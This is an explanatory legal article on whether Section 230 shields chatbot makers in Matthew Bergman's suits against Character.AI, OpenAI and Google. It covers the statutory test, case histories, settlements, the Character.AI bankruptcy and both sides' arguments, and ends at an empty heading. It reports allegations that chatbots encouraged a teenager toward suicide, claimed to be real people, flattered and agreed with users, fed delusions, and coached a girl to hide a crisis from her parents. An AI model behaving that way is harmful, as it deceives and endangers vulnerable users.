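# Section 230 and Matthew Bergman's Lawsuits over AI Chatbots

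## What does Section 230 protect, and which chatbot lawsuits has Bergman brought?

Section 230 is a US federal law (47 U.S.C. § 230) that shields online services from most lawsuits over material that other people post on them. Congress enacted it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, largely in reaction to a 1995 New York ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. The judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, was responsible as a publisher for an anonymous post on its message board because it screened what its users wrote. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer, and Congress wanted to remove that penalty on moderation. The law now covers services ranging from Facebook to restaurant review sites.

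Chatbots don't fit this scheme neatly, because the user types a message but the company's model composes the reply. Matthew Bergman, a Seattle lawyer, has brought at least twelve suits for people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury. Bergman's side argues that the replies are the company's own words and that Section 230 therefore doesn't protect the company. Whether that is right depends on a few phrases in the statute.

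### The text and the three-part test

Section 230(c)(1), the core of the law, bars treating any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Section 230(e)(3) blocks state-law claims that conflict with these rules, which matters here because Bergman's suits rest mostly on state law.

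Courts usually apply (c)(1) as a three-part test, and a defendant must meet all three parts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out a widely used version in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009).

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, which means roughly any service that lets many people reach a server. Websites and apps pass easily.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
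3. Someone else provided that information.

*Barnes* shows how the second part works. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and she said a Yahoo employee promised to remove them but did nothing. The court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim, because deciding whether to remove material is what publishers do. It let her sue over the broken promise, because the duty to keep a promise does not come from being a publisher.

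The third part is harder to apply when two parties contribute to the same text. Suppose a diner posts a review of a restaurant, and the review site's staff add a sentence accusing the chef of theft. The diner is a content provider, but so is the site, because the definition covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. The site therefore cannot escape liability for the accusation by pointing out that the diner wrote the rest. A defendant has to show that it was not even partly responsible for the content at issue, not just that someone else contributed to it.

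### Material contribution

A broad reading of "development" would eliminate the protection, because every website contributes to its users' posts by hosting, formatting and sorting them. The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for someone to share a home. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. It then used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber saw. Two fair housing groups sued for discrimination.

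The court held that the site had helped develop the answers because it required them as a condition of joining and supplied the list of possible replies. The site also had an open box for additional comments, where some users wrote discriminatory things. The court found Roommates.com immune for those comments because it had published them as written and had not prompted anything unlawful.

This led to the material contribution test, under which a service helps to develop content, and so loses protection for it, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A "neutral tool", by contrast, is a feature that people can use for lawful or unlawful ends and that does not itself push them towards the unlawful one. The judges gave the example of a site that edits users' posts. If it corrects the spelling in a defamatory post, it keeps its immunity, because the spelling is not what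 makes the post defamatory. It loses immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a user's statement that somebody did *not* steal a painting, because that edit creates the libel.

Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing discrimination laws do not apply to the choice of a roommate. Getting past Section 230 only allows a plaintiff to continue the case. In a chatbot suit, the plaintiff must still prove a defect and show that it caused the harm.

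### Bergman's firm and the Character.AI suits

Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 in response to what the firm calls a mental health crisis among young social media users. The firm regularly works with the Tech Justice Law Project, a Washington legal group, on the chatbot cases. In a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the two firms say they apply ordinary product liability law to technology companies. Their main claims therefore allege design defects, meaning that a product was unsafe because of how its maker designed it. This matters for the second part of the test because a duty to design a safe product, like Yahoo's duty to keep its promise, is arguably not a publisher's duty.

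The twelve suits, in order of filing, are these.

| Filed | Suit | Court | Defendants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Character Technologies, its two founders, Google | Agreed to settle, January 2026 |
| December 2024 | *A.F. v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Eastern District of Texas | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Agreed to settle, January 2026 |
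| September 2025 | *E.S.* and *Montoya v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Colorado | Character Technologies, Google and others | Agreed to settle, January 2026 |
| September 2025 | *P.J. v. Character Technologies* | Federal, New York | Character Technologies, Google and others | Agreed to settle, January 2026 |
| November 2025 | *Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Madden* and *Brooks v. OpenAI* | California state court, Los Angeles | OpenAI companies, Sam Altman | In the coordinated proceeding |
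| November 2025 | *Lacey*, *Enneking* and *Irwin v. OpenAI* | California state court, San Francisco | OpenAI companies, Sam Altman | In the coordinated proceeding |

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a close attachment to one of the characters. Bergman is Garcia's attorney, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, and the Tech Justice Law Project is co-counsel. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* lists claims including wrongful death, negligence, unjust enrichment and strict product liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it helped develop and finance the product. In May 2025 the trial judge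 let most of the case go forward.

In the Texas suit, the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot encouraged two children towards harmful acts. Three more families sued on 15 September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The two firms have said only that they "collectively" took on five families after Garcia's, so it is unclear whether both firms appear in every later suit.

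None of the five cases reached trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court in a filing that they had a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The deal in Garcia's case covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's CNN report *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*. Nobody has published the terms. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April. In October, CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen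 suicides* (2026) still described all five as cases the company had agreed to settle.

In November 2025 the two firms told the Superior Court of California that they had six cases pending against Character.AI in federal courts, but the reported settlements cover five. The firms probably counted the two Texas families separately, though there may be a sixth suit. They also said that they represented several more families who had not yet sued Character.AI.

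### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal, regulatory and operational pressures. Bergman declined to comment to CNN. Under US bankruptcy law, the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Anyone with an injury claim has to file it in the bankruptcy case and wait alongside the other creditors. A federal district court can still try the claim to decide how much it is worth, but any payment comes out of whatever the company has left.

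The company will mostly be left with the proceeds of a sale. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. A buyer would therefore ordinarily take the app without the old liabilities. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The judge still has to approve the sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around the end of the month.

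That makes about $52 million for everyone with a claim, before the costs of the bankruptcy. The company's creditor list has more than 200 parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small site that reports on AI litigation, found nothing in the early filings it read about how the lawsuits would fare. Families who have settled are presumably creditors too if Character.AI still owed them money on 12 October, but the settlement terms are secret, so there is no way to tell whether it did.

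The automatic halt ordinarily covers only the bankrupt company, so a family that has not settled could in principle still sue its co-defendants, Google and the two founders, unless the bankruptcy judge extends the halt to them. A suit against Google would raise a slightly different Section 230 question, because another company ran the chatbot.

### The suits against OpenAI

The Character.AI cases have settled, and Bergman's pending chatbot suits are mainly against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California state courts on 6 November 2025. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in *Shamblin*. Four of the suits concern deaths by suicide, one of them a 17-year-old's. In the other three, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin*, adult users say ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

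All seven lawsuits concern the same version of the product, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They allege much the same defects: the product stored intimate details in its memory, imitated human empathy, and habitually agreed with whatever the user felt. Like the Florida complaint, they claim strict liability and negligence, and they also include a claim under California's law on unfair business practices.

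Later that month Bergman's clients asked the California courts to assign their seven cases and an eighth, *Raine v. OpenAI*, to one judge. The Raine family's lawyers are at another firm, Edelson. The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare the *Raine* suit in the summer of 2025 but has since left the case. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. So did First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of four more suits that had been proposed for inclusion by the time of the hearing.

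Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order joined twelve actions as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) and recommended San Francisco as the site. Seven of the twelve are Bergman's, and the order does not link his firm to the four late additions. Murphy left out a thirteenth suit, *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which Bergman's clients had listed, because the court had no sign that anyone had given proper notice of it. The coordination judge could consider it later.

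The order also froze the cases, expressly including pleading challenges, until that judge was in place. In California the main pleading challenge is the demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss and usually a defendant's first chance to raise Section 230, so the freeze delayed any ruling on immunity. In May 2026 the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) described the twelve cases as pending and Section 230 as still a defence that AI companies "may" raise.

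Lawyers other than Bergman have brought a newer, similar case. On 4 November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in Santa Clara County, California, alleging that its Gemini chatbot caused a mental health crisis in their daughter, who had no history of mental illness, and coached her to hide it from them. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, similar to those in the OpenAI suits. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) lists lawyers for the family from that firm and Qureshi Law, but none from the Social Media Victims Law Center.

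## Why does Bergman say a chatbot's words are the company's own content?

Bergman's side says a chatbot company's own software writes the replies, so the company can't point to a user who wrote the harmful content, as a social media company usually can. The argument has four steps.

1. Section 230(c)(1) protects a company only for information that another information content provider supplied.
2. The model composes each reply. The user does not write it.
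3. The company built and trained the model, and runs it every time someone sends a message.
4. The company is therefore responsible, at least in part, for creating the reply. That makes the company an information content provider and the reply first-party content.

### The argument in the complaints

Tech Justice Law and Bergman's firm state this conclusion near the start of the original *Garcia* complaint, which they filed in October 2024. They allege that "C.AI" is an information content provider under Section 230(f)(3), and that the claims concern its own activities, not those of third parties. They use "C.AI" loosely, as shorthand both for the app and for the company together with its founders. Under the statute, only a "person or entity" can be an information content provider, so the allegation works only if "C.AI" means the company or the founders.

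Later in the complaint, the lawyers support their argument by saying that the only text a user writes for a character is an optional opening greeting. They say everything else comes from the company's language model and is "C.AI's original content and/or conduct". They also quote the company's description of its characters as a product "powered by our own deep learning models", which it had "built and trained from the ground up".

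The two firms repeated these allegations in the Texas suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024). They added that users have nothing to do with the features that make the characters seem human, and that those features are "material" to all the harms alleged, wording that fits the material contribution test.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true but does not have to accept legal conclusions. Calling the company an information content provider is a legal conclusion, so the argument depends mainly on the factual allegations about who wrote the text. As of October 2025, nobody had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), so Bergman's side had little reason to develop the argument in a brief.

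Camille Carlton, who is not on the legal team, made one of the plainest public statements of the argument. Carlton is policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology. In the center's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Carlton said the company itself developed and designed the language model that produces the outputs, which makes Section 230 "less relevant here". Meetali Jain, Garcia's co-counsel from the Tech Justice Law Project, said in the same conversation that the case might get past Section 230, but left the point about authorship to Carlton.

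Bergman has drawn a similar contrast when discussing child development, without connecting it to Section 230. In *When AI Hurts* (2025), a podcast episode from the Social Media Victims Law Center, he said that children on social media mostly connect with real people, while children on Character.AI engage with a machine.

The third step is easiest to establish against OpenAI, which built GPT-4o itself. It is slightly harder to establish against Character Technologies. Garcia's lawyers allege that after a deal with Google in August 2024, Character Technologies stopped building its own models and began adapting open-source ones, such as Meta's Llama. If so, another company did much of the work of building the models used in later conversations. This probably doesn't protect Character Technologies, because partial responsibility is enough and it still did the final training and ran the finished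 models.

The first-party argument is hardest to apply to Google. The complaint describes Google as a possible "co-creator" of the app because it contributed money, staff and technology. But helping to create a product is not obviously the same as helping to create a particular reply. Google could say that Character Technologies was the "other" information content provider, and the first-party argument does not readily rebut that defense.

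### The design-defect argument

Bergman's other argument is that a design-defect claim treats the defendant as a manufacturer, not a publisher. A manufacturer has to make its product reasonably safe whether or not it publishes anything, so this argument does not depend on who wrote the words.

Garcia's lawyers made this argument in a March 2025 brief opposing dismissal, though they were responding to a First Amendment argument, not one based on Section 230. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), they wrote that the issue was "not simply" what the chatbot did to Garcia's son, but that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave that way. The brief listed specific defects, including the lack of age checks and the lack of a filter for obscene material.

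Some of these defects fit the argument better than others. A company can check ages without reading or changing any replies, so a duty to do so does not look like a publisher's duty. A duty to filter fits less well, because deciding what to block is close to what the *Barnes* court called publishing. In the complaint, the lawyers also object to the three dots the app displays, as if a person were typing, which are plainly a design choice. But their objection that characters insist they are real people is about what the characters say, so it raises the same problem as the filter.

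The two arguments attack different parts of the three-part test, and a defendant has to meet every part, so either argument would be enough for Bergman. If a judge had decided that users provided the content of their chats, Garcia could still have sued over the missing age checks, because that claim does not treat the company as a publisher. If the judge had instead decided that the design claims were really about publishing, Garcia could still have gone ahead as long as the chatbot's words were the company's own, because Section 230 protects only publishers of other people's content. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, separated the two arguments in the same way in its friend-of-the-court brief in another case, *Bride v. Snap* (2023).

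### Where the design-defect argument came from

Bergman carried over the design-defect argument from his social media lawsuits. He needed it there because users had written or filmed most of the harmful material, so he could not say that Meta or TikTok had created it.

The most important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. The parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because Snap could have made the app safer without altering anything its users posted, and the filter and the rewards were Snap's own work.

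Bergman founded his firm later that year. In a 2023 article in the Lewis & Clark Law Review, *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity*, he argued for using product liability law against social media companies. He has made the same case to Congress. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*, he testified that the issue was how platforms design the systems that deliver and amplify third-party content, not whether they should host it.

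Judge Carolyn Kuhl has ruled on this approach in California's coordinated social media cases (JCCP 5255). In October 2023 she rejected the strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims over the platforms' design, holding that Section 230 did not bar them entirely. In July 2024 she identified types of features for which Section 230 does bar claims.

Kuhl applied those rulings in November 2025 to the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. Kuhl's order, the Superior Court of California's *Smith v. TikTok* (2025), denied requests by Meta and Google to end the case before trial. Meta had argued that "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new posts, merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts. Kuhl replied that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself be a cause of harm. K.G.M. had testified that the feature harmed her, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the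 design or the content was to blame.

The jury found against both companies in March 2026. Bergman told CrisisTalk that this was the first jury to hold a social media company accountable for harming young people's mental health, and that it had found malice as well as negligence. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content rather than the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It is unclear how the judge ruled.

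The verdict shows that a jury can accept the distinction between design and content, though it does not bind any other court. Meta's objection also has some merit, because infinite scroll keeps people watching only if the content is worth watching, and that content came from other users.

### What the first-party argument adds

If the company created the chatbot's replies, Section 230 does not protect it for either the design or the content, so a plaintiff may not need to separate the two. Garcia's lawyers allege that a character kept returning to the subject of suicide after her son had raised it. Under the design-defect argument, they have to trace this to how the company built the app, so in the complaint they blame programming that makes the characters seem human. The first-party argument would let them sue over the messages directly.

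This matters because defendants tend to describe such cases as being about content. In August 2025, lawyers for Noam Shazeer, one of Character Technologies' founders, described Garcia's claim as one of harm from "the content of his conversations with Characters". They did so in a motion about whether a Florida court had power over Shazeer, which is an exhibit to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee. If a court accepted that description in a dispute over Section 230, the design-defect argument could fail, but the first-party argument would be unaffected because it assumes that the content did the harm.

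Defeating Section 230 would not remove every obstacle. When Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025, she allowed the product liability claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That limit comes from product liability law, so it would still apply. A plaintiff who wanted to sue over the words themselves would need another kind of claim, such as negligence, and would still have to deal with the First Amendment.

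### Can a company create words that no human chose?

Bergman's response to the First Amendment defense looks inconsistent with his first-party argument, which requires the company to be responsible for creating the chatbot's output. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's suit would punish protected speech. Bergman answered, in an interview with Bloomberg Government, that chatbot output does not communicate any person's thoughts. He called it "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said the point of the technology is that "it is unhooked to human intervention". The developers set some rough parameters, he said, and then the chatbot is "on its own".

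The conflict is sharper in the court filings, and a defence lawyer could use it against Garcia. In the October 2024 complaint, her lawyers alleged that the company "exerts complete control over the model itself". Five months later, Law360 reported, they called the outputs "probabilistic computations" from a system whose inner workings humans often cannot examine, "let alone control".

A defendant could make a serious argument from this. Being "responsible" for creating something arguably requires some say in what it contains. If the company sets rough parameters and the machine does the rest, the company looks more like the supplier of a neutral tool. Fortune (2025) similarly suggested that a platform might avoid liability if its algorithm produces output by neutrally processing what users type. The material contribution test also requires a plaintiff to link the company to whatever makes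 a reply unlawful, which is harder if nobody at the company chose the reply or could have predicted it.

I think Bergman's side has the better answer, and it comes from the statute.

The definition covers an "entity", such as a company, that is responsible for "the creation or development of information". It does not require a human author or a message. For example, the owner of a weather station that posts temperature readings online is responsible for creating the readings, even though they express nobody's thoughts. Whether something counts as speech under the First Amendment is a separate question, so a chatbot's output could be information under Section 230 without being anyone's protected expression.

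Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in 2023 during Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. *When AI Talks Back*, a student law review article, quotes him as saying that AI can generate some forms of content "even according to neutral rules", and that this goes beyond picking or analysing content. If so, neutral processing would not stop the company from being a creator. But his remark was not a ruling.

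The wording of the immunity also helps Bergman, because a defendant has to show that *another* information content provider supplied the words. If nobody created them, there was no other provider, and the immunity still fails. Bergman's remarks help the defendant only if it can name someone else as the source, most obviously the user who typed the prompt.

The two statements about control conflict less than they seem to, because a company can decide how to train a model, what to filter and who may sign up without being able to predict each sentence. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's podcast, Bergman uses the comparison of a car whose brakes fail one time in ten. The manufacturer doesn't know which journey will end in a crash, but it made the brakes. Both "complete control" and "unhooked to human intervention" are still overstatements.

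The more that human choices shape a chatbot's output, the easier it is for Bergman to call the company its creator under Section 230, but the more the output resembles the company's own expression, which could help the company's First Amendment defence. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the speech at issue in *Garcia* as "produced anew" by an application that humans design and program, and Garcia herself told senators that humans had programmed the chatbot. Her lawyers argued in the alternative that even if the output is speech, the Constitution does not protect speech that furthers harmful conduct. This argument lets Bergman's side admit that people shaped the chatbot's words and still contest the First Amendment defence.

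## What do the defendants argue, and what is the best case for immunity?

Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit and relied on the First Amendment instead. OpenAI has pleaded Section 230, but in a suit brought by a law firm other than Bergman's, and press reports don't explain who else OpenAI thinks provided ChatGPT's replies. The best case for immunity therefore comes mainly from the wording of the statute, older rulings about websites and search engines, and a few lawyers and scholars.

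### What Character.AI and Google argued in *Garcia*

In its January 2025 motion, Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment bars lawsuits over harmful speech, with narrow exceptions such as incitement and obscenity. Its lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," he wrote, according to Courthouse News. The company also argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product, so product liability law does not apply. A similar argument had persuaded Judge Kuhl in the California social media cases.

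Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that it had not aided a wrong by investing in Character Technologies and selling it cloud services. The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In her May 2025 ruling, Judge Conway wrote that all the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the claim that the app is not a product.

Reports conflict on whether the motion also raised Section 230, but it probably did not. Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* says the motion does not explicitly cite the law, which fits what Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) reported that Character.AI's lawyers had raised it.

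Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's case, read the omission as a partial admission that the defence is "probably not" valid for chatbots (interview in Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). But a defendant doesn't lose this defence by leaving it out of a motion to dismiss, and the company may have led with its preferred argument. OpenAI pleaded Section 230 less than two months later.

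### Avoiding the question of who is speaking

The First Amendment protects people who want to hear speech as well as people who speak. Character Technologies emphasised the listeners, arguing that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what the characters say. This argument let the company claim protection for the characters' words without identifying the speaker.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who often defends Section 230, thinks this had a tactical benefit. His blog post on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, compares the defence to "speaking in the passive voice", because it asserts the listener's right to the content without naming who created it. That leaves the defendants free to deny in a later case, such as one for defamation, that they published it. Goldman relied on Conway's account of the arguments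 and had not checked the briefs. But Clay Calvert of AEI, who did examine the motion, made a similar point before the ruling. Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) says that the focus on users would let the court avoid deciding whether a chatbot or its creators are speaking.

The company had good reason not to say who writes a character's lines, because the answer that would help its First Amendment argument would weaken its Section 230 argument. If it had told Conway that the lines are its own creative work, like a studio's film script, it would have come close to admitting that it is an information content provider. It would have given up its claim to be an author if it had said that users write them.

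Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that Section 230 does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Being a publisher isn't enough to lose immunity, because Section 230 protects publishers of other people's content. Calo presumably meant that OpenAI is also the source of the content. A chatbot company can admit to publishing a reply and still claim immunity, but admitting that it created the reply would undermine that claim.

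Goldman thinks the defendants gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments by not naming a speaker, and he was uncomfortable with a "right to receive" messages when the recipient was allegedly addicted to them. Garcia's lawyers argued that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker, according to Law360, and that no such speaker had come forward. They also cited a 1983 case in which the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat challenged a city's business licence rules, and the appeals court remarked that Blackie had no free speech rights of his own. Without a person as speaker, Garcia's lawyers wrote, "Defendants cannot have it both ways", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Character Technologies called the comparison with Blackie misplaced. Conway let the company assert its users'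 rights but declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

A defendant can partly escape the dilemma. Courts allow alternative defences, so a company may argue that the output is its own speech and, if not, that it came from someone else. The Supreme Court also said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's selection of other people's posts can be the platform's own expression. On that view, a company can be the speaker of a collection and only the publisher of each item in it. This argument is risky even for social media companies, because a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. The argument is even harder to make for a chatbot, because a typical reply doesn't contain separate posts by other people.

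### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI filed its answer to *Raine*, Jay Edelson's case, not Bergman's, in San Francisco on 25 November 2025. It argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to 1001rss' repost of an NBC News report, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

A company's answer to a complaint typically lists its affirmative defences in a few lines and leaves the argument for later motions. Listing a defence mainly keeps it available. To win on Section 230, OpenAI would have to name the other information content provider, presumably the user, the people who wrote the training text, or both.

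Press coverage of the filing focuses more on what caused Adam Raine's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had passed mental health testing before its release.

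Those points are hard to reconcile with Section 230 immunity. If OpenAI's training and testing deserve credit for the helpful replies, it is difficult to blame the harmful ones on the user alone. OpenAI can fairly respond that Congress did not want to penalise services for trying to moderate, but that argument works only if someone other than OpenAI wrote the reply.

The plea also seems inconsistent with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023. Asked whether Section 230 applied to the company's product, he said he didn't think it was "even the right framework", according to Semafor. The remark could embarrass OpenAI in court, but it doesn't stop the company from raising the defence.

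No public report shows OpenAI raising Section 230 in Bergman's own seven suits, though it may have done so in an unreported filing. The freeze on pleading challenges delayed any demurrer, but OpenAI will probably raise the defence eventually because the suits resemble *Raine*. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intend to file a number of additional cases.

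A federal court could rule on immunity before the California state judge does. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling was about the suit's overlap with the state cases, not immunity.

### Does the statute cover software that rewrites content?

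Section 230 protects more than passive hosting. Its definition of an interactive computer service includes makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. Congress therefore expected some protected services to transform other people's material. If a newspaper article falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes and a chatbot accurately summarises it, the chatbot's maker would have a good claim to immunity, because the newspaper provided the accusation and the software digested it.

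However, that list helps only with the first part of the three-part test, because the company must still show that someone else provided the information. Justice Gorsuch seems to have had the same list in mind in his *Gonzalez* remark, where he gave AI-written poetry as an example of content that goes beyond it. A companion chatbot's messages are more like that poetry than like a summary.

### Does the user's prompt make the reply third-party content?

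Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for immunity in a March 2023 essay for Techdirt, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT's output depends on users' requests and on text other people wrote, and compared it to search snippets and autocomplete.

The argument about prompts is strongest when the user supplies the harmful content. If someone asks a chatbot to write a post calling a named neighbour a thief, the accusation comes from the user. The argument applies to a small extent in Bergman's three delusion cases, because OpenAI could argue that the chatbot repeated a false belief the user had typed in.

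But a person who suspects he has made a world-changing discovery has more reason to believe it once an apparently knowledgeable adviser agrees. Partial responsibility for the content is enough under Section 230, so the user's contribution does not remove the company's responsibility.

The last exchange that Conway quoted in *Garcia* shows how a court might separate the user's words from the model's. Setzer wrote that he would come home to the character, and the character asked him to do so as soon as possible. Setzer introduced the phrase, but Garcia sued over the encouragement, which the model wrote.

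A few weeks before Miers, Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, reached the opposite conclusion in a Lawfare article, *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*. He expected courts to treat the makers of language models as information content providers, at least in part. He feared that liability would slow the technology down, and his reading of the law is more persuasive because it went against what he wanted. Perault later became head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led Character Technologies' 2023 funding round.

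Miers and Perault wrote within months of ChatGPT's release, well before Bergman's first chatbot lawsuit. Miers's comparison with search fits a chatbot that answers factual questions better than it fits an app whose characters profess love.

### Does the training text make it third-party content?

A language model learns from text that other people wrote. A defendant could argue that the model's replies only recombine that text, so the original authors are the "other" content providers.

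Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, accepts a limited version of this argument. She told Nolan in October 2025 that immunity often survives when AI is "extractive", meaning it pulls quotations or snippets as a search engine does. But she said chatbots also generate new text tailored to the user's prompt, which looks "far more like authored speech".

Eugene Volokh, then at UCLA, addressed the recombination argument in a 2023 article on AI and defamation, *Large Libel Models?* He argued that if a program produces a false accusation from training text that doesn't contain it, the company has materially contributed to what makes the output unlawful. Human writers also learn their words from other people, but they are still responsible for their own libels. In October 2025, Volokh defended chatbot companies on First Amendment grounds, telling Bloomberg Government that a jury shouldn't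 decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too favourably. This is consistent with his 2023 view of Section 230 and may even support it, since he was comparing chatbot output to authored works.

The word "provided" in Section 230 is a further obstacle for the defendants. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the operator of a mailing list had forwarded an email to subscribers, and the Ninth Circuit held that immunity depended on whether the operator could reasonably have thought the sender meant it for publication online. Someone who posted on a forum about their own depression meant the post to be published, but hardly as a chatbot's advice to a stranger. The training-data argument is stronger when a model reproduces a passage word for word, and strongest when it links to the source.

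### Is the model a neutral tool?

Courts have sometimes protected companies that used software to turn users' information into something new. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), fake locksmiths had posted misleading details about their locations, which search engines converted into pins on a map. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the pins were still third-party content, partly because the search engines used the same automatic process for honest and dishonest businesses.

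A chatbot company could make the same argument about its model, which applies one process to every prompt. Even the model's tendency to agree with whatever the user feels, which Bergman's clients complain about, is arguably neutral because it applies to cheerful and desperate users alike. This is probably the defendants' best answer under the material contribution test.

*Marshall's Locksmith* is hard to apply to chatbots because the falsehood in that case came from the fake locksmiths, and the map only displayed it. A chatbot that invents a fact or encourages someone to hurt himself may not be repeating anything another person said. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that judges tend to stretch Section 230 as far as they can. Yet he concluded that its text doesn't protect AI platforms, because the code and the product belong to the platform.

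### Do users write the characters?

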